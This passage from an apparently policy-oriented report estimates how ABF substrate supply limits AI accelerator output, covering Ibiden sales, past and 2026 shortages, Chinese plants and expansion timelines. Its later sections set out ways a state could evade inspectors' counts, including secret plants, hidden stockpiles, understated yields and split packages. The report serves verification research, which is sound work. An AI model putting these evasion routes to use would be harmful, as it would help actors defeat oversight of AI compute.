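No public source gives the number of accelerator-class substrates made worldwide, so the nearest comparison is Ibiden's sales to Nvidia. The calculation above implies that Nvidia needed about 5.9 million substrates in 2025. Calendar 2025 covers a quarter of one Ibiden financial year and three quarters of the next. If sales were even within each financial year, Nvidia bought about ¥111 billion ($743 million) worth from Ibiden in calendar 2025.

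| Assumed price | Substrates Ibiden sold to Nvidia | Compared with the 5.9 million needed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 14.9 million | 2.5 times as many |
| $100 | 7.4 million | 1.3 times as many |
| $127 | 5.9 million | Equal |
| $200 | 3.7 million | 0.6 times as many |

Most of this gap therefore comes from the price. If Ibiden supplied substrates for all of Nvidia's accelerators and nothing else, the average substrate cost $127. That is plausible, since Epoch AI allows $250 to $800 per accelerator for all parts other than processor chips, memory and CoWoS. With KGI's dimensions for Hopper and Blackwell, it equals about $27,000 per square metre, more than three times the highest average on SemiAnalysis' scale for Japan. The low price of $50 was probably much too low for Blackwell.

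The estimated price of an accelerator substrate could be higher or lower depending on what Nvidia bought from Ibiden and how much it bought from other makers. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's usual Blackwell systems contain one Grace server processor for every two Blackwells, so up to 1.6 million Grace processors needed substrates too. If a fifth of Nvidia's payments to Ibiden were for processor and switch substrates, the accelerator substrates cost about $101 each. If all the payments were for accelerator substrates but other makers supplied a fifth of them, the price was about $159.

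Measured by area, which price doesn't affect, allocation accounts for nearly all of the gap. Nvidia's 5.9 million substrates covered about 28,000 square metres. In the earlier example based on SemiAnalysis' charts, Japan made about 257,000 square metres in a year, nine times as much. The rest went into other products, many of which use substrates too small or simple for an accelerator.

Stock is the least certain of the three explanations. Ibiden holds only about 25 days of finished goods, but Nvidia had $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Epoch AI assumes that memory makes up around half of the raw materials for AI chips and that the rest includes substrates. If substrates made up just 5 per cent of the $3.8 billion, at $127 each, Nvidia had 1.5 million of them, a quarter of the number it used in 2025. An inspector would need to count that stock before relying on a one-year limit.

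Prices are also changing, so the 2025 figure won't apply to later years. Quartr's *Ibiden Q2 2027 earnings summary* (2026) reports that in October Ibiden raised its profit forecast for the following financial year without raising its sales forecast, citing higher selling prices and a more valuable mix of products.

An inspector can't use the $127 average price to set a limit, because the calculation assumes that Epoch AI's figures include every accelerator. If another two million accelerators had gone to undeclared buyers, Ibiden's revenue would be the same, but the true average price would be about $95. Without Ibiden's price list or a count of the substrates, nobody could tell which case was true.

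## What the shortages of 2021–2022 and 2026 show about the limit

The inequality N ≤ (S + K) × a is true whether or not substrates are scarce, but substrates limit output only when they are scarcer than every other part a chip needs. In that case, chipmakers should have finished silicon that they can't sell because they have no substrates to mount it on. The industry ran short of ABF substrates in 2021–2022 and again in 2026, with a surplus in between. Buyers clearly wanted more substrates than they could get in both shortages, but it is much harder to show how many chips went unmade.

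### How the first shortage came about

Substrate makers had lost money on earlier booms. Wu and Mochizuki (2021), in *Shares of this obscure chip component supplier have surged by over 1200%*, write that ABF substrate sales surged with the internet boom of the early 2000s, then fell when smartphones began to replace PCs. Sales recovered from about 2018, when 5G network equipment and larger server chips created new demand, but the makers were slow to trust the recovery. SEMI adds that customers had pushed prices down so far that the makers' finances were weak.

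In 2020, people working and studying at home bought PCs, and cloud companies bought servers. Servers and network equipment also needed larger substrates with more layers, so demand for plant capacity grew faster than the number of chips. Plant fires at Unimicron in October 2020 and February 2021 made the shortage worse. The fires can't have been the main cause, because the trade press had already reported shortages in the summers of 2019 and 2020, according to 3D InCites.

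AMD reportedly moved some orders from Unimicron to Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus, apparently within months of the first fire. If so, a customer can switch between established suppliers much faster than it can approve a new one.

By then customers were waiting 14 weeks or more for substrates, and plants were waiting up to a year for key machines. Broadcom told customers that the wait for its main router chips would be 70 weeks instead of 63, and a person familiar with the matter attributed the increase to substrates. Only the extra seven weeks are evidence of a worsening substrate shortage, because the first 63 could have had several causes.

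Plants could add little capacity at first because machines took so long to arrive. In early 2021, Tom's Hardware reported that Unimicron, Nan Ya and Kinsus could raise production by only about 10 per cent from 2021 to 2022, partly because many of their high-end substrates were defective. Nan Ya planned to have 40 per cent more capacity in 2023 than in 2020, an increase of about 12 per cent a year.

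Kinsus planned to expand faster, from 12 million substrates a month to 16 million during 2021, but a count of substrates means little without their size. If they were all the size of the PC substrate in the earlier example, the increase would take as much plant capacity as making 2.6 million accelerator substrates of 80 × 80 millimetres a year. Smaller substrates would take less.

Citigroup analysts expected supply to grow by 16 per cent a year until 2024 and demand by 18 to 19 per cent. Even if the two had started equal, demand would have been 5 to 8 per cent above supply after three years. Unimicron had already allocated most of its ABF capacity until 2025, and people in the industry told Wu and Mochizuki that supplies would probably stay tight until at least then.

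### How many chips went unmade

Total output of PC chips almost certainly rose during the shortage. Intel told investors in January 2022 that the PC industry had grown by about 15 per cent in 2021, its best year in a decade. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Q2 2021*, Intel sold 33 per cent more PC processors in the second quarter of 2021 than a year before. Any loss is the difference between what the industry sold and what it would have sold with enough substrates, and nobody observed the second figure.

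In July 2021, Intel said that it could not fully meet customers' demand, and that shortages of substrates and other components would lower its PC revenue in the third quarter (Intel, 2021). It still raised its forecast of total revenue for the year by $1 billion. It expected PC revenue for 2021 to be flat or slightly down, but that revenue rose by 1 per cent (Intel, 2022).

The fourth quarter looks more like a shortage. HotHardware's *Intel Banged Out Its Best Revenues In Company History* reports that Intel's PC volumes fell by 18 per cent from a year earlier, mostly in notebooks, which Intel said were the hardest hit by shortages across the industry. But HotHardware also points to Apple, which was replacing Intel's processors with its own. AnandTech's *Intel Reports Q4 2021 and FY 2021 Earnings* notes that demand for Chromebooks had slumped and that Intel had no new notebook processors to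 ship that quarter. Intel also sold 7 per cent more desktop processors, which need ABF substrates too. A lack of substrates may explain part of the fall in notebooks, but not the whole 18 per cent.

Notebook makers were also short of parts other than substrates. In May 2021, Cutress (2021) reported in *Intel’s Chief Revenue Officer* that Intel had enough silicon but that substrates, Wi-Fi parts and display panels were short. A notebook that never shipped might have lacked any of the three.

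Intel's programmable chips are a clearer case of capped output. Their revenue was $486 million in the second quarter, when Intel said demand greatly exceeded supply, and $484 million in the fourth. A scarce input would explain flat sales despite unmet demand. But Intel blamed "supply constraints" without naming the input, which may have been wafers rather than substrates.

Intel also ran something close to an experiment in May 2021, when it took over work from its substrate suppliers. Until then it had attached some of the capacitors on one side of its processor substrates and left the other side to the suppliers. Attaching them on both sides, at its factory in Vietnam, freed the suppliers to make more substrates. According to an Intel statement in AIwire's *Intel Taps Factory Network to Overcome Substrate Shortages* (2022), this let the company deliver millions more units over the following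 year and brought in more than $2 billion in revenue.

More substrates led to more finished chips, so substrates must have been the scarcest part for at least some of Intel's products. The effect was modest, since two billion dollars is about 5 per cent of Intel's 2021 PC revenue and less than 3 per cent of its total revenue. Intel published the figure to praise its own factory, so it may be too high. It also covers only the sales Intel saved and excludes the orders it still could not fill.

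In the Vietnam project, the suppliers shipped more without building a plant, so an inspector who took their past output as their maximum would have set the limit too low. A limit based on panel-passes would still have held, because makers attach capacitors after the last build-up pass. If handing over that step did let the suppliers ship more, their laminators and plating baths had probably not been running at full capacity.

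AMD seems to have had a worse chip shortage than Intel. Tom's Hardware described AMD's shortages as "extreme", and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts that the substrate industry had invested too little and that AMD was paying for capacity reserved for its own use. AMD (2022) mentions investments in long-term supply capacity in its cash flow for the fourth quarter of 2021, but does not separate substrates from other supplies. The payments show that AMD expected to sell more chips if it had more substrates, but not how many more.

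Prices are even weaker evidence. In 2021 a substrate cost from about 50 cents to more than $20 for the best server processors, and one analyst thought Nan Ya could charge 35 per cent more in 2022. Analysts expected Nan Ya's revenue to rise by 33 per cent in 2021 and its operating profit almost to triple. If its output grew by 12 per cent, in line with its average planned expansion, revenue per piece would have risen by 19 per cent because of higher prices or more expensive products. Revenue growth would then have overstated the growth in output almost threefold. CRN's *Intel Expects CPU Shortage To Worsen In Q3 As PC Sales Grow* (2021) reports that Intel did not pass on all of its suppliers' price increases to its customers.

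So the first shortage probably cost Intel a few per cent of its sales, and AMD perhaps more. There is even less evidence for accelerators. Nvidia's executives also warned about substrates in 2021, but they gave no number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *GPU Supply Hopes Grow as ABF Substrate Shortages Reportedly Ease* (2022) reported that graphics card makers expected to ship more once new substrate capacity opened around the middle of that year. However, card shipments in 2022 are a poor test of the substrate limit, because collapsing cryptocurrency prices reduced demand for the cards at the same time.

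### Idle lines in 2023 and 2024

The shortage ended before 2025. After buying many PCs during the pandemic, people bought fewer, which left PC makers with unsold stock. AMD reported that its revenue from PC processors fell by 25 per cent in 2023 while the industry used up its inventory. Unimicron's sales of midrange ABF substrates dropped significantly in the same year, according to DIGITIMES.

This company had allocated most of its ABF capacity until 2025. A reservation gives the customer a claim on the machines, but it doesn't oblige people to buy PCs. If PC demand falls, the customer may pay a penalty, delay its orders or renegotiate, depending on the contract. Reserved capacity is therefore not a forecast of production.

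Many of the plants that companies ordered during the shortage could only begin production after it had ended and demand had fallen. In 2021, Samsung Electro-Mechanics announced a 1 trillion won (about $720 million) plant in Vietnam. It planned to start production there in the second half of 2023 but started later, apparently in 2024.

In a surplus, a limit based on capacity quickly becomes loose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that plants can process 10 million panel-passes a year and use all of that capacity. They then expand to 13 million, but demand falls and they use only 8 million. The limit has risen although production has fallen, and it is now about 1.6 times what it would be if the inspector counted the panels that went through the machines. It is still a valid upper bound, and in one respect realistic, because a cheat could use the idle lines.

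The surplus was also uneven. DIGITIMES reported, probably in early 2024, that Unimicron had raised its planned investment for the year by nearly 40 per cent, to NT$24.2 billion. A company with idle midrange lines would probably not do that unless it expected to need different machines for high-end products. By mid-2025 Ibiden's Ogaki plant was full. An average utilisation rate for the whole industry would not have shown these differences.

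### The shortage of 2026

Unimicron's chairman, T. J. Tseng, was about right when he predicted that shortages were unlikely to return before the first quarter of 2026. In July, *AI demand pushes global ABF substrate market into shortage* (Wang, 2026) reported that rising demand for ordinary processors, graphics processors and custom chips was tightening supply, and that the pressure was expected to last through 2028.

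A lack of T-glass was the first cause to attract attention. By September the main problem was equipment, according to *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment* (Wu, 2026). Wu links the pressure to accelerators and server processors that combine more computing cores, more connections and more complex packaging.

The cause of a shortage determines which figure gives the tighter limit. While cloth is scarce, some machines sit idle, and cloth deliveries give a tighter limit than plant capacity. Once cloth is available again, plant capacity sets the limit. An inspector who tracks only one will have the tighter figure only part of the time, so it is better to calculate both and use the lower.

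By August the large buyers were reserving capacity through 2028 and, Wang reported, urging the makers to plan expansions for 2029 and 2030. In October, Wang (2026) reported in *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* that high-end capacity would fall short of demand in 2026 and that the gap would probably widen in the next two years. These forecasts may be right, but so far they rest on the same kind of evidence as the predictions of 2021. Buyers who fear a shortage order more than they need, and suppliers can't easily tell the extra orders from real demand.

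The planned investments are much larger this time. Ibiden's ¥500 billion programme covers the three fiscal years from April 2026 to March 2029 and is about twice the annual sales of its electronics segment. Work will start at the Gama plant, followed by Ono, according to I-Connect007's *Ibiden Approves ¥500 Billion Electronics Investment, Expands IC Substrate Capacity* (2026). Unimicron is concentrating its new capacity at its Guangfu and Yangmei sites in Taiwan. In September it also bought a plant at Hukou from the tyre maker Bridgestone for more than NT$10 billion, or about $300 million. Using the existing building should save some construction time.

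Customers are paying for much of this in advance. In October, Nvidia announced prepayments to Ibiden, Unimicron and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, meant to raise their substrate capacity to 2.5 times the current level within three years. 张 puts the payment to Ibiden alone at several billion dollars. Wang also reported talks with AT&S, Kinsus, Nan Ya and a subsidiary of Zhen Ding, another Taiwanese group. The agreement with Kinsus followed three weeks later.

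It is less clear whether the shortage is holding back accelerator output. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced the October deals, he said that capacity was the bottleneck. But the same deals also covered packaging, chip testing and optical parts. For example, Amkor, a packaging company, is to increase its interposer wafer capacity by more than 300 per cent by the end of 2028. A company that expects to grow quickly has to expand every input, so these payments don't show which is scarcest.

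NVIDIA also says that its Vera Rubin systems began shipping in volume in the third quarter of 2026, in the middle of the shortage, so it evidently had enough substrates to launch its newest and largest product. It might have shipped more with a better supply, but an inspector would need the kind of evidence Intel provided in 2021 to establish that, such as processors and memory waiting in a warehouse for substrates.

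### From decision to full output

The most useful dates come from Ibiden's Ono plant. Ibiden's board approved the plant's expansion in February 2026, four months after it opened. According to 张, the expansion is meant to triple the plant's present capacity, and the new lines should start to ramp up in the first quarter of 2028, about two years after the board's decision. This fits Ibiden's own schedule, in which the first new capacity is due in fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028.

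A line takes time to reach full output because engineers have to install the remaining machines and raise the yield. Other companies' schedules suggest this takes about a year. Unimicron expects to start ramping up its new lines at Guangfu in the second quarter of 2027 and to reach full use by the middle of 2028, and Kinsus also allows roughly a year. If Ono takes as long, it will reach full output in early 2029, three years after the decision.

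| Project | Approved or announced | First output | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Vietnam (new plant) | 2021 | Planned for second half of 2023; apparently 2024 | Unknown |
| Ibiden, Ono (expansion) | February 2026 | First quarter of 2028 | Early 2029 (estimate) |
| Unimicron, Guangfu (expansion) | October 2026 | Second quarter of 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| Kinsus, Taoyuan (existing campus) | November 2026 | Second half of 2027 | Third quarter of 2028 |

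The second column dates the two Taiwanese projects from their agreements with Nvidia, and by that measure they reach first output faster, in six to thirteen months. Unimicron and Kinsus may have ordered machines or started building well before the agreements, so the true times may be longer. For Ono, the listed date may be too early for part of the project. If Ibiden enlarged the project after Nvidia offered to pay, the extra part will have taken less than two years from decision to first output. An inspector should date each project from its first equipment order, which the machine makers can confirm.

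All the dates after 2026 are plans. Delays would only loosen an upper bound, but a plant that starts early could make it false. A government in a hurry could build around the clock, but would find it harder to shorten the wait for machines, which was three to four quarters in 2021. During such a wait, a plant can add build-up capacity only with machines that someone has already ordered or built. Next year's capacity therefore can't exceed that of the machines already installed, on order or in stock, including second-hand ones.

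### How fast the limit can rise

In 2021, Nan Ya planned to expand by about 12 per cent a year. Nvidia's 2026 target for its three partners is 2.5 times the capacity in three years, an average increase of 36 per cent a year. An estimator who assumed Nan Ya's rate would have expected capacity to grow by only 40 per cent over those three years, compared with the 150 per cent Nvidia is targeting.

The main difference between the two shortages is who bears the risk of adding capacity. In 2021, most makers were spending their own money and remembered the last slump. A maker with large prepayments can order more machines because the customer shares the loss if demand falls. Advance payments are therefore an early sign that a limit will rise. Ibiden already held ¥81 billion in advance payments at the end of March 2026, before Nvidia announced its October deals. The next annual report should show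 how much the balance has grown.

An invented example shows how to include a new line in next year's limit. Plants can process 10 million panel-passes a year, and a new line with a capacity of 2 million a year is due to start in July. If the line ramps up evenly over twelve months, it will average a quarter of its capacity from July to December and add 250,000 panel-passes, for a best estimate of 10.25 million. For an upper bound, the inspector should assume that the line runs at full capacity from the first day, which adds 1 million. If the line could start three months early, it would add 1.5 million, and the limit should be 11.5 million. This cautious limit is only 12 per cent above the best estimate, so there is little reason to rely on a forecast of the ramp-up.

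An inspector who watches only construction sites would miss increases in substrate output that need no new machines, such as those from better yields, tighter panel layouts or customers taking over a production step, as Intel did with capacitors.

### Who goes without

A market-wide shortage doesn't have to reduce accelerator output. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that plants can process 10 million panel-passes and buyers want 11 million, of which 3 million are for accelerators. If accelerator companies outbid everyone else, they get all 3 million and make every accelerator they planned, while the other buyers get 7 million instead of the 8 million they wanted.

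Accelerator companies can afford to outbid other buyers because the substrate is a small part of their costs. The substrate's price, estimated earlier at $127, is about 2 per cent of the $6,400 that a B200 costs to produce. If Nvidia paid three times as much for the substrate, the B200 would cost only 4 per cent more to produce. A maker of cheap notebook processors could not absorb a similar increase as easily.

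The first shortage followed this pattern. Tom's Hardware reported that chipmakers and substrate plants gave priority to expensive products, which left less capacity for entry-level and midrange notebook processors. Automotive chipmakers struggled to get substrates because they had less bargaining power than customers like Intel.

A high bidder can buy only so much at short notice, because other customers have contracts and a line may not be able to make the largest substrates. Wang reports that substrate makers are also spreading their capacity among customers, rather than relying on one, in case demand for AI falls, and that AMD, Intel and Broadcom are also willing to share the risk of expansion. Spreading capacity protects Nvidia's rivals more than it limits accelerator output, since AMD and Broadcom also need substrates for AI chips.

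Long lead times and high prices are evidence that substrate plants are running close to capacity, but not that accelerator output is close to its upper bound, because that bound also includes large substrates that went to other buyers. To find out which buyers received fewer substrates than they ordered, an inspector could ask the companies that buy them for PC and server processors how many they ordered and received each quarter. If their deliveries fell while the plants stayed full, the capacity went to someone else, and the inspector should find out whether it went to declared accelerators.

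## Accelerators the count would miss

The substrate limit fails if someone finishes accelerators on substrates that no inspector counted, or finds a way to do without a large substrate. Uncounted substrates could come from a plant outside the inspection, an earlier stockpile, or a declared plant that records good substrates as scrap. How much each route matters depends on how many accelerators it could supply, how long it takes to prepare, and what traces it leaves.

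### Plants in China

In 2025, plants in mainland China earned about 14 per cent of the world's revenue from FCBGA substrates, the type that accelerators need. If the Chinese government kept inspectors out, S would omit everything these plants make, and the limit would hold only for the rest of the world.

The three largest producers had more than half of that revenue, and at least two of them belong to foreign groups. These two are the Chongqing plant of Austria's AT&S and Leading Technology, a subsidiary of Taiwan's Zhen Ding. Zhen Ding wants to list Leading Technology in Hong Kong to pay for more high-end capacity, according to I-Connect007's *Zhen Ding Board Approves Subsidiary Leading Technology’s Hong Kong Listing Plan*. A foreign parent could give an inspector sales records, but it could not let the inspector into the plant against Beijing's wishes.

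Leading Technology's plant in Shenzhen began volume production in 2024. By the company's own description, it can make substrates of 100 × 100 millimetres with 24 or more layers in volume, which is enough for Rubin. The plant's output at the build-up stage was 727,000 panels in 2025, but the company sold only 123,000. It evidently counts a panel each time it goes through a build-up pass, about six times on average, so the 727,000 are really panel-passes. With the panel layout and ten passes of the earlier 80-millimetre example, the plant could make these numbers of accelerator substrates a year if it made nothing else:

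| Shenzhen site | Million panel-passes a year | Million substrates at 50% yield | Million substrates at 71% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output in 2025 | 0.73 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Machines installed in early 2026 | 1.21 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| First plant fully equipped | 3.36 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Both plants fully equipped | 6.72 | 8.4 | 11.9 |

The company plans to finish equipping the first plant by the end of 2026 and to start production at the second in early 2027. The first date looks optimistic, because the company would have to almost triple its installed capacity in three quarters. But the number of substrates in the last row is about as many as all the world's accelerators used in 2025.

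Shennan Circuits, a mainland company, has made slower progress. SMM's *Shennan Circuits Reports Strong PCB, Packaging Substrate Business Growth & Project Progress* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the company was making substrates of up to 22 layers in volume and samples with 24 or more. A year earlier its limit was 20. Twenty-two layers are more than Rubin needs, but it is still unclear whether Shennan can keep a substrate flat when it is 80 or 100 millimetres wide. Yicai Global's *China Shennan Circuits Surges After Revealing USD926 Million Substrate Plans* describes the CNY 6 billion plan for its Guangzhou plant in June 2021, so reaching 22 layers took almost five years.

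Fastprint, which announced its own Guangzhou plant in February 2022, is further behind. PCD&F's *Xingsen Technology Building FCBGA Production Facility* reported that the company, whose Chinese name is Xingsen, planned trial production for 2023. Fastprint's half-year report (2026) shows that it had spent RMB 3.04 billion on the project by the end of June 2026 and still wasn't producing in large volume. Fastprint says that its technology, capacity and yield are ready, and that large, many-layered pieces make up a growing share of its sample orders. If that is true, it lacks customers, which a government could quickly supply, so an inspector shouldn't enter Fastprint's capacity as zero just because its output is small.

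Zhuhai Access has made FCBGA substrates in volume since 2021, including some for mid-range and high-end processors and graphics chips, according to its listing document (2025). In a later reply to the stock exchange, the company said these substrates are used in packages that combine several chips, among other uses. Neither description establishes that it can make the largest class of substrate.

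None of these companies gives a yield for large substrates. Gao (2026), in *China Circuit Board Makers at the Chokepoint of the AI Race*, writes that Taiwanese makers often achieve yields above 90 per cent and that mainland competitors are 10 to 15 percentage points behind on the most complex boards. These figures cover circuit boards in general, so they are weak evidence about accelerator substrates. Even if they applied, a plant with a yield of 75 per cent instead of 90 would make only a sixth fewer good pieces from the same panels, which would raise its costs but wouldn't keep it from supplying accelerators.

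### Who supplies Huawei

Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two of its earlier 910B processors, according to RCR Wireless' *AI Infra Insights* (2025). TrendForce relays a report that each processor has its own interposer and that one organic substrate connects the two. The 910C therefore fits the rule of one large substrate per accelerator, but an analyst who counted interposers would count each 910C twice.

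The maker of that substrate is not publicly known. Gao reports that Huawei is moving up to 30 per cent of its orders for high-end chip carriers in base stations to mainland companies such as Shennan. Shennan is therefore a plausible supplier for Ascend too, but base-station chips are a different product, and most of those orders evidently still went elsewhere.

Substrate capacity inside China probably wasn't what limited Huawei's output. The estimated 0.9 million accelerators that Huawei and Cambricon sold in 2025 would have needed about 510,000 panel-passes if their substrates were like those in the example. That is 70 per cent of what the Shenzhen plant alone processed that year. The plant had other customers, and over 40 per cent of Leading Technology's revenue came from outside the mainland, but the comparison shows that Huawei didn't depend on Ibiden or Unimicron for quantity.

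### Chinese film, glass cloth and machines

As long as Chinese plants depend on foreign materials, an inspector who can't enter them can still estimate their output from what they buy. The broker 财通证券 (2022) said Huazheng New Material was only starting research on a film for FCBGA substrates. Electronics360's *Packaging materials may be the next AI roadblock* (2026) still called ABF a near monopoly.

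Leading Technology's accounts contain a hint that this may be changing. The company buys ABF from a Japanese supplier, and its spending on it has grown more slowly than its output:

| Period | Spending on ABF (RMB million) | Thousand panel-passes | RMB per panel-pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 83.1 | 446 | 186 |
| 2025 | 108.7 | 727 | 149 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 33.9 | 280 | 121 |

Spending per panel-pass fell by 35 per cent. The company may have bought extra film in 2024 and used it up later, wasted less as the plant matured, or negotiated a discount. It may also have started buying some film from a Chinese producer. An inspector with the supplier's records in square metres could rule out a discount, and should investigate any plant whose film purchases fall behind its output.

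China is further from replacing T-glass in quantity, since Nittobo still makes about 90 per cent of it. Leading Technology's largest suppliers of core material in 2025 were Japanese. The shortage gives Chinese glass makers a strong reason to catch up. Gao expects demand for high-grade glass fibre to exceed supply by about 50 per cent in 2026.

Foreign suppliers have also traditionally dominated the laser drills and exposure machines that substrate plants need, so orders placed with them reveal new capacity, but this may not last. TrendForce (2026) reported in July that Circuit Fabology Microelectronics Equipment had qualified China's first exposure machine for advanced packaging on 510 × 515 millimetre panels and had received orders for it. The machine is meant for panel-level packaging and glass substrates, so it doesn't yet replace the foreign tools on ordinary ABF lines. The state is also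 investing, and TrendForce reports that two of the new shareholders in AKM Meadville, another substrate maker, are affiliated with the third phase of China's national chip fund.

### A secret plant

An undeclared plant could be small. Making 100,000 accelerator substrates of 80 × 80 millimetres a year at a yield of 50 per cent takes 80,000 panel-passes. That is 2.4 per cent of what the first Shenzhen plant can process when fully equipped, and 2.4 per cent of its floor area is about 2,000 square metres. The plant would need more space than that because it needs at least one of every machine, but it would still fit inside an ordinary circuit board factory, where plating baths and chemical deliveries attract no attention.

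If the accelerators were Blackwells, 100,000 of them would equal about 250,000 H100s. They would add only about 1 per cent to the world's 2025 output, but leaving them undeclared would be a serious breach of an agreement that requires states to declare clusters larger than 16 H100s.

Leading Technology can build a large plant in China and start volume production in two to two and a half years, against about five years for a similar plant elsewhere. Learning to make large substrates may take longer than building the plant, as Shennan and Fastprint found. A secret plant would avoid this delay by taking experienced engineers from a declared one, but an inspector could notice their departure. The plant would also need about 42,000 square metres of film a year, which Ajinomoto would have to sell to someone. An inspector is more likely to find the plant by tracking purchases of film, T-glass and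 machines than by searching for the building.

### Stockpiles

A government that expected an agreement could order more substrates than it needed and hide the surplus, which would be easy to store. A million substrates of 80 × 80 millimetres, each about 2 millimetres thick, occupy 13 cubic metres. Even if trays and wrapping multiplied that volume by five, they would fit into one 12-metre shipping container, although their weight of about 30 tonnes would require two. At the estimated $127 each, they would cost $127 million. The Shenzhen plant could have made them in about nine months at its 2025 rate of output and the example's 71 per cent yield.

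Finished substrates deteriorate in storage because their contacts oxidise and their resin absorbs moisture from the air. As a rough guide, makers of ordinary circuit boards commonly guarantee them for six months to a year if the contacts are coated with tin or an organic layer, and for a year or more if they are coated with nickel and gold. These are commercial limits, and a packager can dry old substrates in an oven and test a sample. Substrates sealed in dry nitrogen would probably remain usable for several years with somewhat higher assembly losses, though this is a judgement rather than a measured result. Uncured film is a poorer choice for a stockpile because its resin slowly hardens even in cold storage.

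The number of years a store of substrates lasts is its size divided by the number of undeclared accelerators made per year. A million substrates would support 100,000 undeclared accelerators a year for ten years, if the substrates stayed usable that long, or 500,000 a year for two. Nvidia's legitimate stock, at the earlier estimate's upper limit of 1.5 million, would support 300,000 a year for five years.

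Design changes may make a stockpile of substrates useless before it spoils. Since a substrate fits only one chip design, the owner has to keep making that chip or store the chips too. Storing all the parts is realistic. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the research firm TechInsights took apart several Ascend 910Cs and found TSMC-made processor chips and an older generation of HBM. TrendForce relays a report that Huawei had placed large orders with TSMC before export restrictions took effect. Huawei was therefore probably still building accelerators from parts it had obtained earlier.

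An inspector can look for a stockpile by comparing a company's substrate purchases with its accelerator sales in the years before the agreement. A company that bought 3 million substrates and sold 2 million accelerators should be able to show where the rest went. Without such records, the inspector has to add an allowance for hidden stock to K. This allowance matters less the more years the limit covers.

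### Good pieces recorded as scrap

A declared plant can also hide output by understating its yield. Suppose it starts 100 pieces and 80 of them are good, but it reports a yield of 70 per cent. Ten good pieces disappear from the books, which is one in eight of those that work. In general,

hidden share of good pieces = 1 − reported yield ÷ true yield

If plants with a combined output of 10 million good substrates all did this, they would hide 1.25 million. A plant could begin with its next batch, without any preparation.

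A false yield figure is most believable when an inspector has nothing to compare it with, as with a new product or a maker that has never published a figure. If Gao's 10 to 15 points became the accepted gap between mainland and Taiwanese plants, a mainland plant that had caught up could keep reporting 75 to 80 per cent when it achieved 90. This would hide between 11 and 17 per cent of its good pieces.

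Counting the failed pieces would reveal the false yield. Weights from a waste contractor are a useful check only if the contractor is independent. Leading Technology sold RMB 47 million of scrap to other companies in its parent's group in the first quarter of 2026. This is ordinary, since those companies are licensed to treat the waste, but their weights would be a poor check on the plant.

An inspector who can't verify how much was scrapped can assume that every piece started was good. In the example, this gives a limit of 12.5 million when the true output is 10 million, a slack of 1.25.

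### Packages that change the arithmetic

So far every accelerator has still needed one large ABF substrate. Several newer designs change the material, the structure or the number of substrates.

| Design | Uses ABF | In volume production in late 2026 | One large substrate per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass-core substrate | Usually | No | Yes |
| Substrate with another build-up film | No | Only starting | Yes |
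| EMIB (silicon bridges in the substrate) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EMIB-T | Yes | No, planned for 2027 | Yes |
| Interposer mounted directly on the server board | No | No | No, none |
| Several small packages | Usually | Yes, for weaker processors | No, several small ones |

A glass-core substrate has a sheet of solid glass in the middle instead of resin and glass cloth. The glass can expand about as little as silicon and stays flatter, so it is attractive for very large packages. Manufacturers normally still build the wiring layers on both faces with ABF. RCR Wireless reported that Nippon Electric Glass planned to ship larger glass substrates for AI chips by 2026, and Fastprint lists glass substrates among its exploratory projects.

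A finished glass-core substrate has an area and a number of layers like any other, so an inspector's count would include it, but the balance of T-glass deliveries would miss it because it contains no glass cloth. The first volume producers might be glass companies that aren't on the inspector's list of substrate makers. If glass reduces warping, yields could rise quickly, which would make a limit based on past yields too low.

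New build-up films affect the film balance in the same way. Electronics360 describes several now coming to market, including a resin film from Thintronics and a liquid crystal polymer from Precision Circuit Technologies that can carry lines as narrow as 6 micrometres. Substrate plants could adapt their existing processes to these materials and make accelerator substrates without buying any ABF. An inspector who tracked only Ajinomoto's sales would miss those substrates. The count of finished pieces would still be right, because the definition of an accelerator-class substrate doesn't mention ABF.

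Bridge-based packages still use one ABF substrate each. Intel's EMIB replaces the large interposer with silicon bridges in the substrate, which makes the substrate harder to manufacture. Intel has used EMIB for years in server processors such as the fourth-generation Xeon, and is still preparing EMIB-T for accelerators. AMD's version, EFB, puts the bridges in a layer above the substrate. Wang connects EFB with new orders for Taiwan's substrate makers, which is consistent with the package still needing a substrate.

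#### Mounting the interposer on the server board

A design called CoWoP removes the substrate by joining the interposer directly to a high-density server board. In September 2025, *持续迭代！PCB 行业受益 AI 高速增长* (李, 2025) relayed reports that Nvidia was considering CoWoP for its Rubin generation. An accelerator made this way adds one to N and nothing to S, so the inequality no longer holds.

The board then has to serve as the substrate. Server boards already have enough layers. The compute board of Nvidia's GB200 system has 22 and Rubin's has 24, according to the broker 东吴证券 (2025). But the wiring on server boards is much coarser than a substrate's, and the boards would have to be very flat over a larger area. A defect would also cost more, because the maker would lose a whole board instead of one substrate.

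Nvidia launched Rubin on an ABF substrate after all, and there is no sign that any company makes accelerators with CoWoP in volume. A switch to CoWoP would be hard to hide, since board makers would have to buy higher-resolution exposure machines and packagers would ship interposers without substrates. If it happened, an inspector could count the new boards and the accelerator positions on each.

#### Splitting one accelerator into several packages

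A designer could also divide an accelerator into packages smaller than the proposed cutoff of 2,000 square millimetres. A quarter of a Blackwell would be a processor chip of about 430 square millimetres with two stacks of HBM, for a total chip area of 650 square millimetres. Hopper's substrate has about twice the area of the chips on it. At that ratio, the quarter-size package would need a substrate of roughly 1,340 square millimetres, or 37 by 37 millimetres, which is almost exactly the size of the PC substrate in the earlier example. None of the four packages would enter the count.

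The four small substrates would also take up less plant capacity. With six build-up passes each and the example's defect rate, they would need about a third of the panel-passes of one 80-millimetre substrate. If plants made 200 million PC substrates a year and 5 per cent were really for accelerators, those pieces could carry the equivalent of 2.5 million Blackwells, provided that the cheat also had the processor chips and memory.

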